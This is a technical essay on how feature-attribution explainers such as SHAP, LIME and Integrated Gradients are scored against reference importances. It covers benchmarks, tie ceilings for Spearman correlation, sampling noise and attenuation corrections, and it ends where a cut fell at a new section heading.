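A linear model's coefficients can be the wrong reference for attributions at a single input, even though they are part of the model itself. Take the model f = 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂, where both features average zero. At the input (0.1, 2), x₁ contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the output and x₂ contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.60, so x₂ ranks first by contribution despite its smaller coefficient. If the features are independent, these contributions are also the exact SHAP values. An explainer that reported them without error would get a Spearman correlation of −1 against the coefficients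 and a recall at 1 of 0.

The order reverses whenever x₂ is more than 7/3 times as far from zero as x₁. If both features follow a standard normal distribution, that happens for about 26% of inputs, so perfect SHAP values would have an average Spearman correlation of only 0.48.

*OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explainers, makes this comparison on a larger scale. It has seven real tabular datasets and a synthetic one, with a logistic regression and a neural network trained on each. For the logistic regressions, the coefficients serve as the reference for every prediction. The benchmark scores six explainers and a baseline that assigns importances at random, using up to 1,000 test cases per dataset.

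Two of the datasets are HELOC, with 23 features for each of 9,871 homeowners who applied for a line of credit, and Adult Income, with 13 features for each of 45,222 people. The table gives the Spearman correlation and the feature agreement, averaged over several values of k. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

| Explainer | HELOC: Spearman | HELOC: feature agreement | Adult: Spearman | Adult: feature agreement |
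|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.003 | 0.188 |
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.876 | 0.924 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.319 | 0.363 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.359 |

*OpenXAI* describes its feature agreement scores as averages over every possible k, but a random ranking of HELOC's 23 features would then average 0.52. The reported score for the random baseline is 0.149, close to the 0.152 expected from averaging over k = 1 to 6. The other datasets show much the same pattern, so the scores seem to cover only the top quarter of the features. SHAP's 0.195 on HELOC is therefore barely better than chance.

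The gradient's perfect scores follow from algebra. In a logistic regression, the gradient for each feature is its coefficient multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. That factor is the same for every feature, so the gradient always ranks features exactly as the coefficients do. Across the seven real datasets, SHAP's correlation ranges from −0.05 to 0.32, and *OpenXAI* presents the results as an example of how a benchmark can reveal explainers' limitations. Because the gradient matches this reference by construction, SHAP's lower scores don't by themselves show that it fails on even the simplest models.

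Integrated Gradients normally multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline. The method gets a correlation of 1.000 on HELOC only because *OpenXAI* turned this multiplication off, leaving just the average gradient. With the multiplication on and a baseline of zero, the method would rank features by coefficient times value, as gradient times input does, and its correlation would drop to 0.291.

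The reference can also be each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, argues that coefficients suit global explanations, and that a reference for a single prediction should depend on the input. For logistic regression, the paper describes using this product, which is the feature's contribution to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

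Under that reference, gradient times input would score 1.000. The plain gradient would score 0.291 on HELOC, because a Spearman correlation stays the same when the explainer and the reference swap places. The scores would change even though the methods had not. SHAP, like gradient times input, measures a feature's contribution rather than the model's sensitivity to it, so its low scores are due more to a difference in definition than to an error.

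### The function that generated the data

Researchers who create synthetic data know which features determine the outcome, so they can use those features as the gold set for any model trained on the data, but the model may rely on other features. *OpenXAI* gives an example with four features, in which only A and B determine the outcome, but A is correlated with C and B with D. A model could then predict accurately from C and D alone. An explainer that correctly named C and D would get a recall at 2 of 0, and one that wrongly named A and B would get 1.00. *OpenXAI* credits this criticism to Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, who made it in 2021 about explanations of graph neural networks.

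Naming A and B would be right if the question were about the data rather than the model. A doctor who wants to know what drives a disease needs an explanation that is true to the data, whatever shortcuts the model takes, but an auditor who wants to know why the model refused a loan needs one that is faithful to the model, including its shortcuts.

An explainer may score badly because its attributions are wrong or because the model never learned the intended function. Akhavan Rahnama calls this ambiguity the blame problem.

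*OpenXAI* addresses this with a data generator designed to prevent the model from using other features in place of the right ones. It draws points in well-separated clusters, and the features are independent within each cluster. Each cluster has its own random weights, and each feature has a 25% chance of mattering in a given cluster. The paper argues that the most accurate possible model must follow the reference, because correcting a model that relied on the wrong features, or on the right ones in the wrong order of importance, would make it more accurate.

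This argument applies only to the most accurate possible model, but researchers have to explain the models they trained. On the synthetic dataset, the neural network in *OpenXAI* was 90.3% accurate and the logistic regression 81.8%. A logistic regression has one coefficient per feature, so it cannot reproduce the generator's different weights for each of ten clusters. The benchmark scores explanations of the logistic regression against its coefficients rather than the generator's weights.

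Akhavan Rahnama shows a mismatch between the reference importances and a neural network trained on four such clusters. In one cluster, the horizontal feature has no importance in the reference, yet the network's nearest decision boundary separates points by that feature. One likely reason is that the network must also distinguish between clusters, and the feature that identifies a cluster may have no weight within it.

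### Forcing the model to use known features

Another solution is to make every other feature useless for predicting the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) starts with real images or text, replaces the labels with random ones, and adds a feature that matches the new labels. Nothing else predicts those labels, so a model that is highly accurate on new examples must be using the added feature.

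In one experiment, they trained 100 classifiers on pairs of similar bird species, with the images in one class altered by a watermark, blurring or another change. About 70% of the classifiers were more than 95% accurate, and nearly all the attribution for those should have been inside the altered region. SHAP did best of five explainers, with an average of 69% inside. But the region covered an average of 40% of the image, so a random attribution would have put about 40% there. Corrected for chance in the same way as recall, SHAP's score is 0.48.

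Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, and a classifier trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate. It used attention, a mechanism that weights the words when combining them into a summary of the review. Some researchers treat these weights as importances. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than equal weights would give them. The network mixed information between words before computing the weights, so information about an article could reach the prediction through another word.

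It is possible to pass this test. Classifiers that first select a few words and then predict from only those words picked out the articles with near-perfect precision and recall in all but one setting.

The method needs the coin flips. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a 2020 benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, in which each picture showed a dog or a bird on a background that always matched the animal. The benchmark counted only attributions to the background as correct. But a model trained on these pictures was highly accurate when shown only the background, only the animal, or both, so an attribution to the animal could have been right.

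If the original labels keep some of their meaning, the reference is a range of values. For example, when 80% of the labels stay the same and the model is nearly perfect, the planted feature's share of the importance could be anywhere from 70% to 100% under the Shapley definition.

Planted features provide a gold set without an order, so they suit recall and precision but not Spearman correlation. A model trained on random labels may also behave differently from the one people want explained. Zhou and colleagues recommend using planted features as a dry run, to check that an explainer can find known features before applying it to the real model.

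### Measuring the model's own behaviour

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure how a model's output responds to changes in its input, so they don't have to assume what the model has learned. For tabular data, they trained a neural network on three features, each on a scale of 100 steps. A feature's reference importance at a given input is the change in the network's output when the feature drops by one step. This describes the trained network even if it learned the wrong function.

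But it still favours one type of explainer, because the change in output over a tiny step is almost proportional to the gradient. On a similarity measure where 1 means the two distributions of importance are identical, the plain gradient scores 0.980, far above Integrated Gradients (0.642) and SHAP (0.601). Those two compared the input with a baseline of zero, so they measured the effect of a much larger change. As with the coefficients, much of the gap probably comes from the definition of importance.

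LIME came last with 0.560, although it came close to the coefficients in *OpenXAI*. The two tests differ in several ways, but LIME's settings are a likely cause of the different results. In *OpenXAI* it sampled points very close to the input, so it estimated the slope, whereas Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had it replace features with zero. So an explainer's name is not enough to tell which quantity it measures.

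### Another explainer's scores

Another explainer is the easiest reference to obtain, because it can produce scores for almost any model. Jain and Wallace used this kind of reference in 2019 when they argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions. Part of their evidence, as *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) recounts, was that attention correlated only weakly with gradient times input and with the effect of leaving out each word. Other researchers raised concerns about this approach, but several later papers adopted it. Some presented closer agreement with other explainers as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

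Neely and colleagues tested whether established explainers agree with one another. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. In the eight-feature example, A's tau is 0.29 and B's is 0.79.

They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, two approximations of SHAP, and DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from a baseline input back through the network. They explained predictions on 500 examples from each of five language datasets, using a BiLSTM (an older type of network that reads text word by word in both directions) and DistilBERT (a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models).

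| Average Kendall's tau | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Explainers with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Explainers with attention | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On the BiLSTM, the explainers agreed with one another much more than with attention, which would support the case against attention. On DistilBERT, they agreed with attention slightly more than with one another, so if agreement measured fidelity, attention would be the most faithful of the six methods there. Agreement between individual pairs also depended heavily on the model. On one set of film reviews, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 on the BiLSTM and 0.05 on DistilBERT.

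High agreement is also weak evidence, because two explainers may share a calculation and its errors. On the same reviews, Integrated Gradients and the SHAP approximation derived from it had a tau of 0.97 on the BiLSTM. Neely and colleagues left such pairs out of their averages.

The low agreement on DistilBERT could mean that most of the explainers are wrong about it, or that they correctly describe different things. Neely and colleagues favour the second reading and argue that many rankings may be equally faithful. For instance, if two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, it is unclear which should rank first. Their study had no independent reference, so it cannot show which reading is right. They conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate explainers.

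Agreement can still show whether two explainers are interchangeable. The average tau between the two SHAP approximations was only 0.28. Both estimate SHAP values, so different definitions of importance are a less likely cause of the disagreement than for other pairs, and at least one approximation may be inaccurate.

### Evaluating explanations without a reference

Rawal and colleagues propose doing without references. They set out three principles for a measure of explanation quality:

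- Local contextualization: the measure should not always prefer the same explanation when the input changes.
- Model relativism: it should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs, unlike those in the data. This rules out many tests that remove or alter features.

They argue that Spearman correlation and the agreement measures violate local contextualization when the reference is a set of coefficients, because the coefficients are the same for every input. They argue that this also violates model relativism, because models with very different weights can have the same ranking.

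The objection about inputs is strong if the explainer measures contributions, but weaker if it measures gradients, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. Using coefficient times value as the reference avoids the objection, because that product changes with the input. The objection about models applies only to changes that keep the weights in the same order. If the weights changed from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7, an explanation's score would change too.

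Their alternative, AXE, tests whether the features that an explainer ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output:

1. For each input, take the n features with the largest absolute scores.
2. Using only those features, find the k most similar inputs in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for the original input from its outputs for those k neighbours.
4. Calculate how often these predictions are correct across the dataset.

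Suppose the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model predicts 1 whenever x₁ is positive. If the explanation for the point (2, 2) is x₁, nearly all the neighbours it leads to have a prediction of 1, so it scores about 1.0. An explanation of x₂ scores about 0.5, because it leads to neighbours from both sides of x₁ = 0.

Rawal and colleagues also apply AXE to the diabetes prediction on which SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagreed about the direction of BMI's effect. With n = 4 and k = 5, SHAP scores 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. With only five neighbours, a single neighbour accounts for a difference of 0.2. The scores cannot show which method was right about the direction of BMI's effect, because AXE ignores the signs of attributions.

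A stronger test used models that discriminate by sex or race but are built to make LIME or SHAP name a harmless feature instead. Rawal and colleagues built ten such cases from three datasets. In all ten, AXE scored explanations that named the protected feature above those that named the harmless one. Two measures that alter the inputs failed in half of their 20 comparisons. This is good evidence for AXE, but each model used only one feature, which makes the task easier. The test also relied on a reference, because the researchers knew which feature each model used.

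AXE treats a feature as important if it predicts the model's output, which fails for proxies. If C were nearly a copy of A and D nearly a copy of B, an explanation naming A and B would score about as well as one naming C and D, although the model used only C and D. AXE would not penalize the correct explanation, but it could not identify the wrong one. Its scores also depend on n, k and how the features are scaled, because scaling affects which inputs count as similar.

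### Matching the reference to the explainer

AXE also favours some definitions of importance over others. Return to the model f = 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ at the input (0.1, 2), and suppose that the features are independent and standard normal and that the model predicts "yes" when f is above zero. Four reasonable questions give these answers:

| Question | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| How much would the output rise if the feature rose by one? | 0.70 | 0.30 |
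| How far does the feature's value move the output from its average? | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| How far does the feature move the output on average, ignoring direction? | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| What share of inputs with the same value for this feature also get a "yes"? | 59% | 80% |

The last row is roughly what AXE measures when n is 1. It ranks x₂ first, as SHAP does, so AXE would score SHAP higher than the gradient at this input even if both were calculated perfectly.

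A reference is still informative when it measures the quantity the explainer estimates, because a low score then points to a real error. With the settings in *OpenXAI*, LIME estimates the slope, so the coefficients are a fair reference, and its correlation of 0.946 on HELOC shows a small but real inaccuracy. The errors were more obvious near the top of the ranking, where LIME put only 68% of the features in exactly the right place. SHAP's correlation of 0.291 on the same dataset doesn't show whether SHAP is inaccurate, because SHAP doesn't estimate the slope. To test SHAP on a linear model with independent features, one could compare its estimates with the exact formula, w(x − E[x]).

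Akhavan Rahnama points out that success on a simple model does not guarantee success on a complex one. But some neural networks are small enough to provide a matched reference themselves. The network that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained has only three features, which can be present or missing in eight combinations. Running the network on all eight, with the same baseline used for SHAP's estimates, would give exact SHAP values for each prediction. Any difference between the two would be an error in the estimates.

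## Irrelevant features, ties and noisy scores

A correct explainer can get a low score even when the reference measures the right quantity. One common cause is null features, which have a reference importance of exactly zero and are independent of the other features. They are tied in the reference, but explainers tend to give them slightly different small scores, and Spearman correlation ranks them by those differences.

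Some of these small scores are sampling error, but others are accurate, because a fitted model can slightly use features unrelated to the outcome. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports that null features had a small positive importance in neural networks and nearest-neighbour models in some tests with highly correlated features, though much less than the relevant features had.

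### The ceiling that ties create

Suppose that t of the n features are null. An explainer ranks the relevant features correctly at the top and gives the null features distinct small scores. Its Spearman correlation follows in three steps:

1. All the null features have the same reference rank R, their midrank. This is also the average of the ranks S that the explainer gives them. The rankings are identical for the relevant features, so Σ(R − R̄)(S − S̄) equals Σ(R − R̄)².
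2. The correlation therefore simplifies to √(Σ(R − R̄)² / Σ(S − S̄)²).
3. The explainer's ranking has no ties, so its sum of squares is (n³ − n)/12. The tie lowers the reference's sum by (t³ − t)/12.

This gives a ceiling of

ρ = √(1 − (t³ − t)/(n³ − n))

With 20 features, 15 of them null, no ranking without ties can have a Spearman correlation above √(1 − 3,360/7,980), or 0.761. The order of the null features doesn't affect the score, so averaging over many predictions doesn't remove this limit.

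| Relevant features out of 20 | Null features | Spearman ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.936 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.761 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.699 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.521 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.378 |

The ceiling depends almost entirely on the share of null features when the list is long, but even one tied pair matters in a short list. The diabetes patient's age and blood pressure have equal SHAP values, so an explainer that separated them could score at most 0.949 against those values. With one tied pair among 20 features, the ceiling would be 0.9996. *Transformation of Mean Opinion Scores* (2020) similarly reports that unrecognised ties in speech quality ratings strongly affect Spearman correlation when there are fewer than 15 items. Ties also matter when economists compare parents' income ranks with their children's. Chetverikov and Wilhelm (2024) warn in *Inference for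 Rank-Rank Regressions* that the estimated slope can be highly sensitive to how ties are treated.

Null features can also hide mistakes. Take the case with five relevant features, keep those five at the top, but reverse their order:

| Order of the five relevant features | Scores for the 15 null features | Spearman | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Small and distinct | 0.761 | 1.00 |
| Reversed | Small and distinct | 0.721 | 1.00 |
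| Correct | Exactly zero | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Reversed | Exactly zero | 0.948 | 1.00 |

An explainer that gets the order of the relevant features completely wrong has a Spearman correlation of 0.948 if it gives the null features exact zeros, higher than the 0.761 for an explainer that orders the relevant features correctly but gives the null features tiny non-zero scores.

The reversal lowers the correlation so little because most of the score comes from separating relevant features from null ones. Of the reference's sum of squares of 385, 375 comes from the gap between the two groups and only 10 from the order of the relevant features. A small mistake at the boundary can lower the correlation more than the full reversal does. If the explainer kept the relevant features in order but swapped the fifth with the null feature in eighth place, the correlation would be 0.713.

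The maximum correlation also differs between explainers. LIME can select a few features and leave the rest at zero. An explainer that ranked the five relevant features correctly and gave ten of the 15 null features a score of exactly zero would have a correlation of 0.813. An equally accurate explainer that gave every feature a nonzero score would have a lower correlation.

### The AGOP-IxG benchmark

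Katakam tested five explainers on three synthetic tasks that each have 20 features, most of them irrelevant. In every task, the data generator computes three scores for each row, adds a little random noise, and labels the row with the class whose score is highest.

| Task | Score for class 0 | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted sum of x₀ to x₄ | The same features with other weights | The same features with other weights |
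| Sparse | sin(x₀) + x₁² | x₂x₃ + x₄ | cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃² |
| Interaction | x₀x₁ + x₂ | x₃x₄ + x₅ | x₀x₃ + x₁x₄ |

Katakam generated 5,000 rows for each task and trained a neural network on 80% of them. The network was 92.1% accurate on the remaining rows in the linear task, 85.1% in the sparse task and 84.0% in the interaction task. The reference for each prediction is gradient times input, calculated on the true score and rescaled in the same way as the attributions.

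The five explainers are SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and AGOP-IxG. AGOP-IxG summarises the gradients from all the training rows in a matrix and keeps only the directions in which the output changes most. It then multiplies each new gradient by that matrix, and multiplies the result by the features' distances from their averages. This is meant to filter out changes peculiar to one row.

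The scores below are averages over four runs, each with new data and a new network, and cover only correct predictions. Noise mass is the share of total attribution that goes to features with a reference importance of zero, so lower is better.

| Task | Explainer | Spearman | Top-k precision | Noise mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| Linear | LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
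| Linear | SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| Linear | Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 |
| Linear | Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.299 |
| Sparse | AGOP-IxG | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.244 |
| Sparse | SHAP | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.409 |
| Sparse | Integrated Gradients | 0.403 | 0.441 | 0.453 |
| Sparse | Gradient times input | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.461 |
| Sparse | LIME | 0.358 | 0.423 | 0.619 |
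| Interaction | AGOP-IxG | 0.534 | 0.521 | 0.402 |
| Interaction | SHAP | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| Interaction | Integrated Gradients | 0.432 | 0.463 | 0.526 |
| Interaction | Gradient times input | 0.431 | 0.467 | 0.536 |
| Interaction | LIME | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.629 |

AGOP-IxG has the highest Spearman correlation and the lowest noise mass in all three tasks, although its lead over SHAP in the sparse task is about as large as the variation between runs. It also takes at most 0.1 seconds per dataset, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP.

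LIME's correlation falls from 0.696 in the linear task to 0.230 in the interaction task. Katakam points out that LIME fits a linear model, which suits a linear task. LIME's sampling probably matters too. If x₀ and x₁ are both centred on zero, raising x₀ increases x₀x₁ when x₁ is positive and decreases it when x₁ is negative, so a line fitted over a wide area can miss x₀'s effect.

An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) divided synthetic data into six regions, each with its own three relevant features. LIME's default sampling is spread as widely as the training data, and with it LIME often picked the features that defined the regions instead of the relevant ones. With a spread ten times narrower, LIME recovered the three relevant features for a point in one region.

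### Reading the benchmark against its ceilings

Katakam doesn't report ceilings, but the tie formula gives them. In the linear task, every class's score uses all five informative features, so the ceiling is 0.761. AGOP-IxG scores 0.707, which is 93% of the ceiling.

For the other two tasks, the ceiling depends on which score the reference describes. The linear task's formula uses the weights of a single class. If the nonlinear tasks do the same, only the features in the predicted class's own score have non-zero reference importance. There are two or three such features in the sparse task and three or four in the interaction task. This reading is likely but not certain, because the paper says only that it takes slopes of "the true score function".

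| Task | Non-zero features (class 0, 1, 2) | Spearman ceiling (class 0, 1, 2) | Best reported Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5, 5, 5 | 0.761, 0.761, 0.761 | 0.707 |
| Sparse | 2, 3, 3 | 0.521, 0.622, 0.622 | 0.516 |
| Interaction | 3, 3, 4 | 0.622, 0.622, 0.699 | 0.534 |

The highest possible overall score depends on how many predictions fall in each class. If the classes were equally common in the sparse task, the maximum would be 0.588, and AGOP-IxG's 0.516 would be 88% of it. If the reference instead covered all five informative features, the maximum would be 0.761, and AGOP-IxG would be well below it.

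The lower ceilings cannot explain most of LIME's fall. LIME reached 91% of the ceiling in the linear task. At the same percentage, it would have scored between 0.57 and 0.64 in the interaction task, but it scored 0.230.

With so few relevant features, Spearman correlation also barely depends on their order. In a class with three relevant features, reversing them would lower a perfect explainer's correlation only from 0.622 to 0.612. Part of that order is also arbitrary. In the score x₂x₃ + x₄, the slope for x₂ is x₃ and the slope for x₃ is x₂. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives x₂x₃ for both, so they tie, and rounding errors could decide which one the reference ranks higher.

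A faithful explainer may also score poorly against the reference. Adding the same amount to all three class scores never changes which is highest, so the labels depend only on the differences between the scores. For example, a very low x₄ reduces the score for class 1, which makes class 0 more likely to have the highest score. A network could reasonably learn to raise its own class 0 score when x₄ is very low, but the reference would give x₄ an importance of zero for class 0.

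The null features could also have had real effects on the network. Random noise had changed some of the training labels, and the network fitted them all, so it must have memorised some of that noise, possibly by using the null features.

### Top-k precision with fewer than k relevant features

The null features did not affect recall at 5 in the worked example because the gold set had exactly five members. For the nonlinear tasks, Katakam instead compares the explainer's top k features with the reference's top k, where k is five in the sparse task and six in the interaction task. If only three features have non-zero importance, features tied at zero must fill the other two places in the reference's top five.

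The paper gives no rule for choosing among the null features. Suppose the choice is effectively random and a perfect explainer also puts random null features in fourth and fifth place. It would always get the three relevant features right. Each list would also contain two of the 17 null features, and the lists would have 2 × 2/17 = 0.24 null features in common on average, so the expected precision is 3.24/5, or 0.65. With only two relevant features, it would be 0.50.

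In the interaction task, the same calculation gives 0.59 for classes with three relevant features and 0.71 for the class with four. SHAP's 0.515 in the sparse task would then be close to the best possible score, although it looks as if SHAP missed half of the important features. LIME's 0.367 in the interaction task is still poor, because a random ranking would get 0.30.

Software that breaks ties by column order would create a different error. For class 1 in the sparse task, it would fill the reference's last two places with x₀ and x₁, which affect only the other classes' scores. An explainer that wrongly gave those features importance would then get credit for it. Limiting the gold set to features with non-zero importance avoids both problems. A perfect explainer would then have a recall at 5 of 1.00, whether the class had two relevant features or three.

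### Scores that change from run to run

Noise in the scores can separate features that should be tied, and it can also reorder features that differ in importance. LIME and most versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so they can rank features differently each time they explain the same prediction by the same model.

Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on single data points and recorded the top three features each time. On the synthetic data, the top three varied from run to run. The amount of variation depended on the input, however. For one newsgroup post, LIME picked the same three words every time.

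Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They explained each prediction five times, filling in SHAP's missing values from a different background sample of 100 training rows each time, and compared every pair of runs. The results below are for a transformer designed for tabular data.

| Dataset | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | Pairs of runs with a different top feature |
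|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, even the most important feature often changed, but the scores themselves changed much less. Hwang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between the two sets of scores, and almost no pair exceeded their threshold for substantial disagreement. The rankings could change this much because many scores were close together.

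Close scores can lower Spearman correlation in the same way when the reference is measured. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared predicted influences between features inside a diffusion model, a type of image generator, with the measured changes. For the part of the model that handles text, the median Pearson correlation was 0.76 but the median Spearman correlation was 0.56. The strongest influences matched well, while noise determined the order of those with similar predicted values.

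Hwang and colleagues found that larger background samples make SHAP rankings more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 random rows instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs of runs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. Replacing the random rows with 100 cluster averages made the runs agree much more closely, but could also move their rankings further from the reference, SHAP with the full training data as background. For a decision tree on the same dataset, 89% of explanations using cluster averages had a different top three from the reference, compared with 6% of those using random rows.

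Retraining the model also changes the explanations, and on the smaller datasets it generally changed them more than rerunning SHAP did. This is not necessarily an explainer error, because a different model may require a different explanation.

### The attenuation formula

Random errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, gives the classical formula, which Spearman also published in 1904. Rearranged, it is

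observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(explainer's reliability × reference's reliability)

The reliability of a set of scores is the squared correlation between those scores and what they would be without noise. Suppose an explainer's scores would have a correlation of 0.80 with an exact reference if they had no sampling error. If their reliability is 0.81, we should expect to observe a correlation of 0.80 × √0.81 = 0.72. If the reference is also measured with noise and has a reliability of 0.64, the expected correlation drops to 0.72 × √0.64 ≈ 0.58.

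If two runs have independent errors of the same size, the correlation between them estimates the reliability of a single run, even when the noise-free scores are unknown. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) uses this approach for survey-style measurements, splitting the indicators into two sets and correlating the results. It flags or discards splits with a correlation of zero or less, because they measure too little to support a correction.

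"Reliability" has other meanings in research on explanations. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines a reliability index as 1/(1 + drift), where drift is the average change in an explanation after a small change to the input, model or data. This index cannot be used in the attenuation formula. If drift is a straight-line distance, doubling all the scores would lower the index but leave their correlations unchanged.

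The formula corrects only for random errors. Two runs of SHAP with cluster averages might agree almost perfectly, which would suggest a reliability near 1 even if both were far from the reference. The correction can also overshoot. An observed correlation of 0.95 and an estimated reliability of 0.81 give a corrected value of 1.06, which is impossible for a correlation. Moss notes this problem and provides a way to calculate the uncertainty instead of relying on a single corrected figure.

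Ranks add further problems, although the formula happens to work exactly for null features. In the example with 15 null features, two runs that shuffled them independently would have an average Spearman correlation of 0.579. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation, 0.761. Dividing the observed scores of 0.761 and 0.721 by the ceiling gives 1.000 and 0.948, the same scores as with exact zeros.

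The correction for noise fails when noise reorders features whose true importance differs. Suppose each run ranks three features and has a 40% chance of swapping the top two. The average correlation with the reference is 0.80, and the average correlation between runs is 0.76. The corrected value is 0.80/√0.76 = 0.92, although the explainer would score 1 without noise. The formula assumes that errors cancel on average, but the top feature can only move down, so its average rank is 1.4 instead of 1.

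Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), in *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations*, found conditions under which random errors always pull Kendall's tau towards zero, but no comparably simple conditions for Spearman correlation. Their correction reduced the mean squared error by 50–85% in samples of 1,000. It requires an estimate of the size of the random errors, works best when those errors are small, and assumes continuous values. A list of 20 features with 15 tied at zero violates that last assumption and is much shorter than the samples they tested. For attributions, the attenuation formula is therefore better as a rough check than as a way to produce a corrected score.

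### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy for ties is to report the highest achievable score beside the actual one. This requires only the number of tied features, and it prevents readers from mistaking 0.761 for a poor result. But it doesn't make the measure more sensitive to the order of the relevant features, since completely reversing them would still give 95% of the highest achievable score.

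**Thresholding** sets small scores to zero, which restores the ties among null features but can also erase features that matter. If the threshold in the example zeroed all 15 null features and the two weakest relevant ones, the Spearman correlation would be 0.817, higher than the 0.761 obtained when the explainer ranked all five relevant features correctly. Recall at 5 would fall from 1.00 to about 0.65, assuming that random choices among the zeros fill the last two places. Choosing the threshold to maximise Spearman correlation could therefore make the explanation worse, so setting it on separate data is safer.

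The set of features that score zero can also change between runs. Hwang and colleagues limited SHAP to ten non-zero scores on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features. On average, two runs shared only about five of their ten non-zero features.

**Dropping the null features** before calculating the correlation makes it depend only on the order of the relevant ones. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do this for their rank measure. In the example, the correct order would score 1 and the reversed order −1. However, an explainer could rank all 15 null features above the relevant ones and still score 1, so recall or noise mass should be reported as well. The correlation also becomes much noisier with fewer features. For random rankings, its standard deviation rises from 0.23 with 20 features to 0.50 with five. With two features, as in one class of the sparse task, it can only be 1 or −1.

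Averaging repeated runs reduces sampling error. If two single runs correlate at 0.50, two five-run averages would correlate at about 0.83. But averaging takes more computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions from Give Me Some Credit once, so five runs would take about five days.

Averaging does not remove the tie ceiling either. The null features' scores will almost never be exactly equal, however small they become, so Spearman correlation will still rank them. Gradient methods have the same problem because they seldom return exact zeros, even though their scores are usually identical on every run.

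Repeated runs are more useful when researchers also look at how much the ranks vary. Hwang and colleagues suggest treating a feature as part of a stable core if it is in the top three in at least four of five runs. The median German Credit applicant had three such features. One applicant had none, although the model gave that person a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. For that applicant, the size of the loan ranked anywhere from first to sixth and the number of existing credits from second to eleventh, so the top three features from a single run would have looked more certain than they were.

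## Redundant features and the lack of a single correct order

Redundant features are harder to rank than null features, which tie because none of them matters. Redundant features do matter, but they carry largely the same information. If a hospital records each patient's weight in kilograms and again in pounds, a model can use either column or a mixture of both. More than one set of importance values for the two columns is then reasonable, and an explainer's score depends on which set the reference uses.

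### Three definitions of importance

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define importance for a whole population, using the best possible predictions instead of a fitted model's. Let v(S) be the predictive value of a set of features S, meaning how much lower the prediction error is with S than with the best constant guess. For squared error, v(S) is the variance in the outcome that S explains. Three importances for feature j, out of p features, follow from it:

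- **Marginal importance** is v({j}), the value of the feature on its own.
- **Conditional importance** is v(all features) − v(all features except j), which is what the feature adds once all the others are known. LOCO estimates this quantity.
- **Shapley importance** is Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], summed over every set S that leaves out j. As with SHAP, this is the feature's average contribution over every possible order.

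They also define structural importance, which is 1 if the best predictor needs the feature and 0 if some function of the other features could replace it exactly. The features with a value of 1 form a gold set with no order.

The right definition of importance depends on the decision. A clinic that can run only one test needs the marginal importance of each test, while a clinic deciding whether to add a test to its existing ones needs the conditional importance. Shapley importance is useful when several measurements reflect the same thing and the credit has to be divided among them. The three measures are equal if the features are independent and the outcome is a sum of their separate effects, but they differ when features are redundant.

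### One copied feature

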